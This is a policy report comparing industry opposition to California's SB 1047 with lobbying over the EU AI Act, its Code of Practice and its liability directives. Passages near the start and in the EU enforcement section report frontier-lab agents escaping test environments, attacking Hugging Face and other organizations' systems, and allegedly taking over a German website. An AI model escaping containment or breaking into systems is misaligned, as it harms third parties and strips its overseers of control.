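California could still sue a frontier developer after the veto. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its title page, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law lets officials sue to stop conditions that harm or endanger the community.

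The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, deliberately removed or omitted safeguards, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

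Other states have turned to general laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT in June 2026. Its claims include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack might have violated state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

These laws may expose a developer to less predictable penalties than SB 1047 would have. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, a thousand violations could bring $10 million in penalties, as much as a first violation of SB 1047 involving a $100 million model. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. Defeating SB 1047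 therefore gave companies little certainty about attorney-general suits.

California's case only partly tests suits brought before harm occurs, because the agents had already attacked another company. But the state also wants to stop OpenAI's testing practices before they cause worse harm. Its claim that OpenAI misrepresented its precautions resembles the enforcement Anthropic was willing to accept in 2024, when it proposed letting the state sue companies for false statements about their protocols.

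SB 1047 would have made it easier for the state to get information. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. Under the bill, the attorney general could have demanded the company's unredacted protocol and audit reports. SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 requires companies to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

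Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, since the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own and made no exception for tests. The state would still have had to show that the models were large enough and that the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. To win a penalty, it would also have had to prove a violation. The bill's release duties did not apply to "reasonable evaluation". The two sides would therefore probably have argued over whether it was reasonable to test hacking models without their usual safeguards in an environment they could escape.

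## Did softening the bill reduce the opposition?

On August 15, 2024, Wiener announced amendments that removed the perjury provision and the Frontier Model Division, lowered the standard to reasonable care, and tied the main penalties to harm or an imminent threat. He said the changes addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" but did not include everything people had asked for, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

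The amendments allow a rough test of what caused the opposition. If one feature was the main reason a group opposed the bill, removing it should have led the group to support the bill, or at least to stop fighting it. If the group kept fighting, its other reasons must have been enough on their own, so the removed feature was not decisive. The test can't show that any remaining feature was decisive, because most opponents gave several reasons and the amendments were all made at once, two weeks before the final votes.

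### The letters before and after

Five letters came before the amendments. In March, CCIA and seven other groups wrote in a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. BSA (2024), a trade association for business-software companies, wrote on June 11, and the think tanks including the International Center for Law & Economics wrote the same month. Anthropic sent its proposals on July 23, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote on August 2.

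Six statements followed the amendments. OpenAI (2024) and Anthropic (2024) each wrote on August 21, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies issued their *Floor Alert* the same month. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, wrote jointly with the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) on August 30. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) led a request for a veto on September 6, and BSA (2024) commented again in a blog post on September 17.

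The marks in the table are this report's interpretations of the letters, and some are debatable. "Penalties before harm" means a complaint that the state could punish a company when nobody had been hurt, not that the penalties were too large. "Vagueness" includes complaints that the necessary safety standards did not exist yet.

| Letter | Liability for others' misuse | Determination before training | Shutdown | Penalties before harm | Perjury or criminal liability | New agency | Vagueness | Cloud duties | Should be federal |
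|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA and Chamber coalition, March | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BSA, June | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly |
| International Center for Law & Economics and others, June | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly |
| Anthropic, July | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | Partly | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
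| *Amendments, August 15* | | | | | | | | | |
| OpenAI, August 21 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Anthropic, August 21 | – | – | – | Partly | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | – |
| California Chamber of Commerce coalition, August | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SIIA and CTA, August 30 | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| California Chamber of Commerce coalition, September | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
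| BSA, September | Partly | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

All five early letters objected to criminal liability for perjury and to the new agency, the Frontier Model Division. After the amendments, nobody in the table objected to criminal liability, and only Anthropic still worried about the agency's powers, some of which had moved to another office. But of the three groups that appear in both halves of the table (the Chamber coalition, BSA and Anthropic), only Anthropic changed its position. So neither criminal liability nor the agency can have been decisive for the Chamber coalition or BSA.

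In the table, only Anthropic objected to penalties before harm. The Chamber coalition and Andreessen Horowitz had complained about the size of the penalties and the deletion of models. The legislature's largest concession on enforcement therefore addressed an objection that the trade groups in the table had not raised, which helps explain who changed position.

The objection to liability for other people's misuse still appeared in four of the six later statements, counting BSA's partial mark. So did the argument that the issue belonged to the federal government. These two objections are the best remaining candidates for what drove the opposition, but the table's eleven rows are not fully independent. OpenAI was a member of BSA, and SIIA had signed the Chamber coalition's March letter before writing its own in August.

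Some groups also appear to have copied from each other or from a common draft. In its August 6 letter, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) warned of "severe unintended consequences" in a sentence that also appears in the think tanks' June letter. It took other passages almost directly from the Chamber coalition. It also objected to a requirement that was no longer in the bill, to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. NVCA dropped that complaint in its September 12 letter, but its main sentence on compliance costs and liability risks closely matched one in the *Floor Alert*. Adding these two letters to the table would mostly count the same drafts twice.

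Letters to legislators are also a poor guide to private motives, because a company that feared being sued might well have thought it wiser to write about start-ups and Congress. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that cosponsored the bill, told CalMatters that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what worried companies. He may be right, but he was a sponsor guessing at his opponents' motives. The same article reports that opponents had stressed the testing requirements and the cost of compliance.

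### Anthropic moves

Legislators met only some of Anthropic's July demands, and the company described the new bill as about halfway between its own version and the original. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain. He laid out the pros and cons without asking Newsom to sign the bill.

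Anthropic listed the duty to adopt a safety and security protocol and be honest about it among the bill's benefits. Several leading developers already had such protocols, but others did not, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. Anthropic expected compliance to be feasible for companies like itself.

The second benefit was the bill's liability rule. Anthropic wrote that the bill clarified existing tort law, so that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and tied their liability to the quality of their protocols. The company thought this would encourage protocols that prevented catastrophes. It argued that if the bill required only transparency, a company could publish a very weak plan and face no consequence beyond public disapproval.

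Anthropic's remaining concerns were about compliance and early enforcement:

- The Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who would check whether a developer had met every duty, including the duty of reasonable care. Anthropic feared that the agency might end up setting detailed safety standards through the audits.
- The attorney general could still seek an injunction over any part of the bill before harm occurred.
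- The bill still had the customer checks for cloud companies, the short deadline for incident reports and the broad whistleblower protections that Anthropic had opposed in July.

Anthropic changed its position even though the liability rule remained, and it cited that rule as a reason to like the bill. This is the clearest evidence in the letters against the view that developers feared liability most. But it comes from only one company, which had already offered to change its position on stated terms.

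Amodei also wrote that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until "very late in the process". If so, softening the bill in March might have worked better than softening it in August, though the Chamber coalition's reaction to earlier amendments makes that doubtful.

### The Chamber coalition stays put

In April, legislators made the pre-training determination optional, a change the coalition called "a distinction without a difference". In a letter of May 8, SIIA (2024) and nine other groups in the coalition pointed out that the new exemption had much the same definition as the old determination, and that a company without the exemption still had all the other duties. They acknowledged that the attorney general could now choose whether to sue over a suspected violation. But they wrote that none of the amendments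 eased their concerns, and that some, such as one allowing punitive damages, made the bill worse.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies responded similarly in August, conceding that recent amendments had "touched on certain concerns", such as perjury and the timing of training. By September they called these issues "at the edges of the bill" and named only perjury. In both documents, they listed "untenable liability risks" first among their remaining concerns, followed by the cloud duties and the shutdown requirement, and then vagueness. The coalition had grown from eight groups in March to fourteen.

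The amendments also softened liability, so that the bill required only reasonable care, but in September the coalition still said that developers would be liable "regardless of culpability". Its continued objection to liability is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that liability mattered more to the coalition than perjury did.

The coalition had not updated its cloud objection either. In August and September it was still quoting the word "deploy", which the legislature had changed to "train" in June. The objection still had some force, because predicting whether a customer means to train a model is also a burden. But the amendment could not win over the coalition while the coalition was still objecting to the old text.

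It may also be that no amendment would have been enough. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told Newsom there was "no fixing this bill", although they offered to support an executive order or another bill the following year, perhaps building on new federal safety standards. The offer committed them to little, because it came in September, when the bill was already on the governor's desk.

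Other trade groups combined objections to liability with different complaints. SIIA and CTA argued that SB 1047 assumed developers could make their models safe "if faced with the specter of legal liability", when no standards yet existed for measuring the risk of misuse. They were partly concerned that developers could not know what would satisfy a court. Clearer safety standards might have eased that concern, but not their other objection, that the law should target the people who misuse models.

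The internet trade association NetChoice and seven other groups accepted that legislators had made the amendments "in good faith", but said the changes could not alter the fundamental problem that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse (NetChoice, 2024). Wiener could not have met that objection without abandoning the bill, because its purpose was to put duties on developers.

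BSA had made the most detailed case against the compliance duties. In June, it warned that a clerical error giving an employee brief access to a model's parameters could count as a reportable incident. It also thought that requiring companies to describe weaknesses in their protocols might give attackers instructions. In September, BSA recalled its earlier warning that the bill was complex and unworkable, but repeated only one specific objection, that the bill would "blur the roles and responsibilities" of the companies that build and use AI. This fits the liability explanation, but BSA's silence on its other objections is weak evidence because it gave SB 1047 only a short paragraph in a post about several bills.

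Not every opponent complained about liability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* of August 22, 2024, arguing that the bill was premature, duplicated federal work and could hinder the use of open-source models. The letter did not mention lawsuits or damages.

### OpenAI and the federal objection

OpenAI's letter to Wiener, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, rests almost entirely on the argument that frontier AI should be a federal responsibility. Kwon wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks affect national security, and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. He argued that if states competed with the federal government for the few people who understand these risks, both would handle them less well. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies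 out of California.

Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the new Board of Frontier Models only to say that they belonged at the federal level. He did not call any of the duties unworkable or too expensive, and he did not discuss liability. Wiener also said that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill could be implemented, but Kwon's letter contains no such statement.

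No amendment to a state bill could have answered this objection, so we can't tell from OpenAI's opposition after August which provisions it disliked. The objection also applies equally to liability and to compliance duties. A company could have written the same letter because it feared lawsuits, because it feared audits, or because it sincerely wanted a federal version of SB 1047.

No federal version of the bill was on offer. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one would give the federal AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would pay for AI education. None of these provisions would have required a developer to test a model or made it liable for a catastrophe. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did require some reporting, and the Chamber coalition relied on it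 heavily, but CalMatters noted that the Republican Party had promised in its platform to repeal it. Preferring federal rules in August 2024 therefore meant accepting very few rules for the time being. Anthropic agreed that federal regulation might be best in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

The warning that companies would leave was weaker than it sounded. Wiener called it a "tired argument", saying that the bill would apply to any business offering services to Californians, wherever it was based (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger would either save*). Andreessen Horowitz had disputed this, pointing out that the bill did not require a developer to have any connection with California and arguing that courts presume state laws stop at the state's borders.

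Andreessen Horowitz also thought SB 1047 was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has held that a state law may not burden trade between states far more than it benefits the state itself, and the firm said the bill's burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits "essentially nil". This argument depends on the bill's disputed merits, since preventing even one catastrophe in California would have been a large benefit to the state.

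### Democrats in Congress

Several Democrats in California's congressional delegation also opposed the bill, and their letters followed the same pattern. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued in an August 7 letter to Wiener that AI safety was too immature a science to legislate on (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for misuse, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model whose developer could switch it off.

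Eight members of Congress asked Newsom on August 15 to veto the bill, writing that methods for managing AI risk were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that the amendments had brought "great improvements". They praised the new public reporting duties and supported the whistleblower protections, but they still asked the legislature to reject the bill. The letter itself does not mention liability for misuse or kill switches, two of Lofgren's main complaints on August 7, although it came with a staff memo on the amendments. Their remaining objections were the lack of evidence, the threat to open models and the federal interest. They argued that restricting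 open releases in California would achieve little, because someone in another state could post the same model online.

The federal argument was unusual coming from these two. They said they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption (federal law overriding state law), but that here the state should defer. Their example shows that softening the bill could change an opponent's reasons without changing their position. They were politicians, though, so this is only indirect evidence about companies. Industry and the politicians may have influenced each other, since Lofgren's committee staff consulted industry and several industry letters then cited her or her colleagues.

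### What Newsom gave as his reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, setting the same strict standards for basic functions as for high-risk uses, such as critical decisions or work with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

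Liability was not among these reasons. Newsom did not mention negligence, damages, lawsuits or the attorney general in the message, nor did he discuss the shutdown duty. He also rejected the argument OpenAI had relied on, disagreeing with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

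Both of his main objections had appeared in the industry's letters. The Chamber coalition had complained since March that the bill equated a model's size with its risk. In June, BSA had raised the issue of context, noting that the same model might support a hospital or suggest a recipe. But the objection to size is awkward for the industry, because a law that also covered small models would burden many more companies.

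A veto message is no more reliable than a lobbyist's letter as evidence of motives. *Lies and deception*, an essay attacking Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, reports that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Roll Call reported that the firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, publicly thanked the governor after the veto. This doesn't prove that lobbying decided the veto, or that liability was the real reason for it.

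Newsom called for "severe consequences for bad actors" that were "clear and enforceable", and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not say whether "bad actors" included AI developers, so it is unclear whether he supported tough enforcement against them. The trade groups had used the term to mean people who misuse models, not the developers who build them.

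## How hard did companies fight the AI Act's duties?

The AI Act gives injured people no claim for damages, yet developers and their allies lobbied over its rules for models from 2022 until the rules were about to take effect. In late 2023 the EU's three largest countries backed calls to replace binding rules on these models with self-regulation. This opposition suggests that liability was not the companies' main fear. They fought some duties much harder than others.

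### OpenAI's white paper

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It put strict duties on "high-risk" uses, in fields such as employment and education, and few or none on the rest. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well because customers could use one model for almost anything. Legislators considered classing these models as high-risk, which would have made developers meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

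Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used Commission records to show how OpenAI resisted the AI Act's duties. Three of its employees met officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also wanted to make safety updates to a model without waiting for officials to reassess it.

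The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped the blanket label. It set a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material, for "foundation models", which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks.

Microsoft and Google had also argued that the burden should fall on whoever applies a model to a risky use, not on whoever builds it. American trade groups made much the same argument against SB 1047 a year later. It seems to be an objection to putting any kind of duty on developers, not just liability, as it appeared to be in the SB 1047 debate, because developers had also used it in Europe against a law with no damages claims.

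In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon withdrew the threat, but it was harsher than anything in OpenAI's letter about SB 1047.

### The executives' letter

On June 30, 2023, more than 150 executives, investors and others published an open letter against Parliament's version of the AI Act. They argued that companies would face "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" (English wording quoted by Fortune, 2023).

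The German text, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), mentions liability only once and does not explain who would be liable or for what. It discusses compliance in more detail, arguing that writing rules for generative AI into a statute and applying them with a "rigid compliance logic" is bureaucratic and inefficient. The signatories wanted the law to state general principles and leave the details to an expert regulator working in dialogue with industry. Anthropic took nearly the opposite view in California, where it worried that an inexperienced agency would set the wrong standards.

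The letter also accepted that safety tests before release and transparency about how companies develop models were essential to examine. The three founders of the French start-up Mistral AI signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. But most of the other signatories came from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Carrefour, which are not known for training large language models, so the letter is better evidence of the views of big European businesses than of frontier developers.

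### Clause by clause

Developers' own objections are clearer in the position papers they sent to governments that autumn, while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group critical of the industry, obtained the papers and published them in *Byte by byte* (2023).

Microsoft asked governments to remove "references to independent experts" from the duties on foundation models, and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. The enacted law matches both requests, though Microsoft's lobbying may or may not have been the reason. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and the Act excludes research and development before a company puts a model on the market.

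Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material. Microsoft called the requirement "disproportionate and burdensome", and Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Google and Meta also objected to reporting their models' environmental impact, while Microsoft wanted to report only energy efficiency. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles.

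The companies disagreed in October, when negotiators were considering stricter rules for the most capable models. Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only those models, while Google wanted negotiators to reject the stricter tier. Google compared the tier to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. The comparison was odd, because the proposed tier included regular vetting by outsiders, which closely resembles a crash test.

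### Three governments ask for self-regulation

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that developers would have faced no penalties at first. The EU could have introduced penalties only after developers had systematically broken the codes and officials had analyzed the failures. A parliamentary official called the paper "a declaration of war".

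The countries reversed their position under pressure from their own AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). In France, Mistral had put Cédric O, a former French digital minister, in charge of its EU relations. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that he played a key role in persuading the French government to oppose regulating foundation models. In Germany, the pressure came from the start-up Aleph Alpha.

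A small developer had good reason to dislike a compliance law. Mistral had about 18 employees and had raised €105 million. A hypothetical compliance cost of €5 million a year would have used up almost 5% of that money annually, but would have been negligible for Google. Liability is less of a threat to a start-up with few assets, because it can't pay out more than it has. If companies had cared only about expected damages, Mistral should have been among the least worried.

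According to TechInformed, even this paper would have required developers to write "model cards", short documents with information about a model.

The institutions reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) called it a major victory for the big developers and credited Mistral and Aleph Alpha with helping to win it. That seems overstated, because the Act still had binding duties and fines for models, which the three governments had tried to avoid. But it left most of the detail to a code of practice, which gave the companies another chance to influence the rules.

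### Bargaining over the Code

Independent experts began drafting the Code of Practice in September 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that model developers attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. About 350 other organizations could not attend these workshops. The Commission denied that tech companies had more access than others, according to Euronews (2025).

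Meta complained of "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper on the second draft of the AI Code of Practice, and its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on whether it would take part. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

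The third draft made several concessions:

- On copyright, developers had been supposed to carry out "due diligence" on datasets they got from others. They now had only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information.
- Large-scale illegal discrimination moved from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list they might consider. Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical words.
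- Outside evaluation was no longer the default, according to the human rights organization WITNESS. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* calls this a "retreat".

The companies lost some of these gains in the final Code. It again calls for outside evaluators in most cases, which nearly restores the default.

Copyright caused the worst arguments. A nonprofit participant in the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The trade association BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

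### The call for a pause

In early July 2025, a month before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to begin, 50 European business leaders asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". They included people from Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips. According to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), they wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and pointed out that the Code of Practice was already late.

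The AI Act's duties for models began on schedule, and so did the Commission's power to fine developers a year later. The digital omnibus instead delayed duties for companies that make or use high-risk systems. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argues that lobbying by large tech companies shaped the omnibus. If so, that lobbying won them very little relief from their duties as frontier developers.

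### Who signed

The Commission published the final Code on July 10, 2025. About 26 companies had signed by August 1, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Nearly all the companies that had lobbied hardest therefore signed it.

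Developers could sign the EU's code of practice at any time. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Developers that didn't sign had to show compliance by other means. Companies that signed therefore preferred the code to explaining their own methods to a regulator, but they may still have wanted no such duties.

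Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Kroet reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan did not name a particular duty in that statement. His complaint about uncertainty resembles Meta's objection to SB 1047, that it would have to meet standards that did not yet exist. In both cases Meta was releasing open-weight models and did not know what would satisfy whoever judged it, though in Europe that was a regulator rather than a court.

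Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It thus accepted model evaluations and incident reports but turned down the chapters on transparency and copyright, which mostly involve paperwork.

### The first months of enforcement

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's supervision in the year before enforcement began as "very cooperative".

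The AI Office's first formal requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily after their agents broke into other organizations' systems that summer. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests to both companies.

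By early December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only sent the companies requests and was assessing their replies.

The Act's research exclusion, which resembles the exemption Microsoft asked for in 2023, may help developers more than any concession they won in the Code. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

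The duty to report incidents is already in use. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that allegedly took control of a German website in May (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). But Brando Benifei, one of the members of Parliament who led its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

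### Which duties mattered most to companies

| Duty | Known objections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Strong, from Microsoft, Google and Meta in 2023 and across the industry in 2025 | Kept in the Act; the Code's third draft softened the copyright measures |
| Outside evaluation | Moderate, from Microsoft in 2023 and others in 2025 | Not in Article 55; the Code requires it, with exceptions |
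| Assessing discrimination as a systemic risk | Google and Microsoft | Made optional in the Code's third draft |
| Starting date | 50 business leaders, mostly from outside AI development | No delay for models |
| Technical documentation | Little; the three governments offered model cards | Kept |
| Incident reporting | None known | Kept |

The last row is somewhat uncertain because many of the 2025 lobbying papers are confidential, and most of the public ones come from a group that was looking for the worst of them. A mild complaint about reporting deadlines might never have become public. Still, a year after finding California's reporting deadline too short, Anthropic signed a Code with one even shorter deadline. The Code mostly requires reports only after actual harm, which may have made its deadlines easier to accept.

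In copyright, compliance is hard to separate from liability. Publishing a summary of training data is a compliance duty, but it can give rights holders the evidence they need to sue, since they often can't otherwise tell whether a company used their work. By late 2023 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta were facing copyright suits. Google and Microsoft also complained that the Code's early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof" in copyright law. The compliance duty that companies fought hardest was the one most likely to lead to lawsuits. Fear of being sued may not fully explain their opposition, because they may also have wanted to hide their data from competitors.

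Companies may have accepted the duties that matched what they were already doing. A Stanford study cited in *Byte by byte* compared developers' practices with Parliament's 2023 proposals and found that many models scored especially badly on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use. The companies lobbied against both requirements. By 2025, however, several leading developers already had safety protocols much like the framework the Code requires.

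Companies did not always accept a legal duty to do what they were already doing. OpenAI's white paper called the company's safety measures "industry-leading" and suggested that they were a reason not to class its models as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that companies boasted of such measures but refused to let legislators make them the legal minimum. OpenAI also had a chance to help shape the Code's wording before signing it. One civil society participant thought the drafters wanted to give companies just "enough to get them to sign".

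### Was the fight as fierce as in California?

| | SB 1047 | AI Act's rules for models |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat the rules | Trade groups asked for a veto | Google asked negotiators to reject the stricter tier; three governments sought codes of conduct instead |
| Delay them | Trade groups offered to support another bill the following year | Business leaders sought a two-year pause |
| Amend them | Anthropic offered support in return for a list of changes | Meta's 134-page document; detailed proposals from Google and Microsoft |
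| Leave | OpenAI warned that companies would move away | OpenAI said it might stop operating in Europe, then withdrew the threat |
| Refuse to take part | Never arose, because of the veto | Meta refused the Code; xAI refused two of its three chapters |

Opponents of SB 1047 wanted the whole bill gone, while companies lobbying on the AI Act asked for amendments. This is weak evidence that companies minded the AI Act less, because the Californian bill was easier to defeat. The governor alone could veto it, whereas the AI Act had the support of the Commission and a large parliamentary majority, and covered much more than frontier models. A lobbyist in Brussels who disliked the rules just as much would still have been wise to ask for amendments.

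The European lobbying campaign was very large. Industry and trade associations had 185 of the 277 meetings on AI (67%) that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023, up to mid-October, and 84 of the 97 (87%) held by senior Commission officials. Corporate Europe Observatory puts the tech sector's yearly lobbying budget in the EU at €113 million, up from €97 million in 2021. That budget covers every digital law, so the share spent on the AI Act is unknown, and the total can't be compared directly with spending against a single Californian bill.

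## What became of Europe's separate liability rules?

The AI Act gives injured people no claim for damages because the EU dealt with compensation separately. On September 28, 2022, the Commission proposed two directives, which are EU laws that member states must write into national law. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness with an AI system had caused harm. The other revised the Product Liability Directive, which makes producers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The EU adopted this stricter proposal in 2024 and withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

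### The AI Liability Directive

European countries already let people sue over harm caused by carelessness. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), AI makes such suits harder because the victim must prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, even when the system linking the two is opaque. The proposal kept each country's definition of fault and changed only how victims could prove their case.

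Courts could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the claimant had a plausible case. They would have had to limit each order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. If a defendant ignored the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had broken the duty in question.

Courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if the claimant showed that:

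- the defendant had broken a legal duty directly meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output;
- the output had led to the harm.

The defendant could have rebutted either presumption. For providers of high-risk systems, only breaches of certain AI Act duties, such as those on training data, human oversight and cybersecurity, could have supported the presumption of causation. For other AI systems, that presumption would have applied only if the court thought it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove causation.

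Suppose a company sells an AI tool that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the AI Act. An employer uses the tool and rejects an engineer for a job paying €60,000 a year. She asks the developer for its records, it refuses, and a court orders it to hand them over. The records show that 95% of the CVs in the training data came from men, and the court finds that this broke the Act's rules on data quality.

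Without the directive, the engineer would have to prove that the skewed data lowered her score, which might require an expert to explain the tool's inner workings. With it, she would only have had to show that this was reasonably likely, and that she lost the job because of the low score. The developer would then have had to show that the data made no difference. But if the developer's only breach had been failing to register with an authority, the directive would not have helped her, because the Commission did not consider such a breach likely to influence an AI system's output.

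The proposal would have made some existing safety duties more expensive to break, without creating new ones. In Shavell's model, a firm discounts the harm it might cause by the chance that nobody will sue. Better access to evidence reduces that discount.

The proposed liability directive posed less risk to frontier developers than to companies selling high-risk systems. In July 2024 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updated the text to match the final AI Act, but its list of relevant breaches included none of the duties for general-purpose models. A victim could perhaps have argued that Article 55 of the Act imposed a duty of care under the general rule, but the right to evidence would have covered only high-risk systems.

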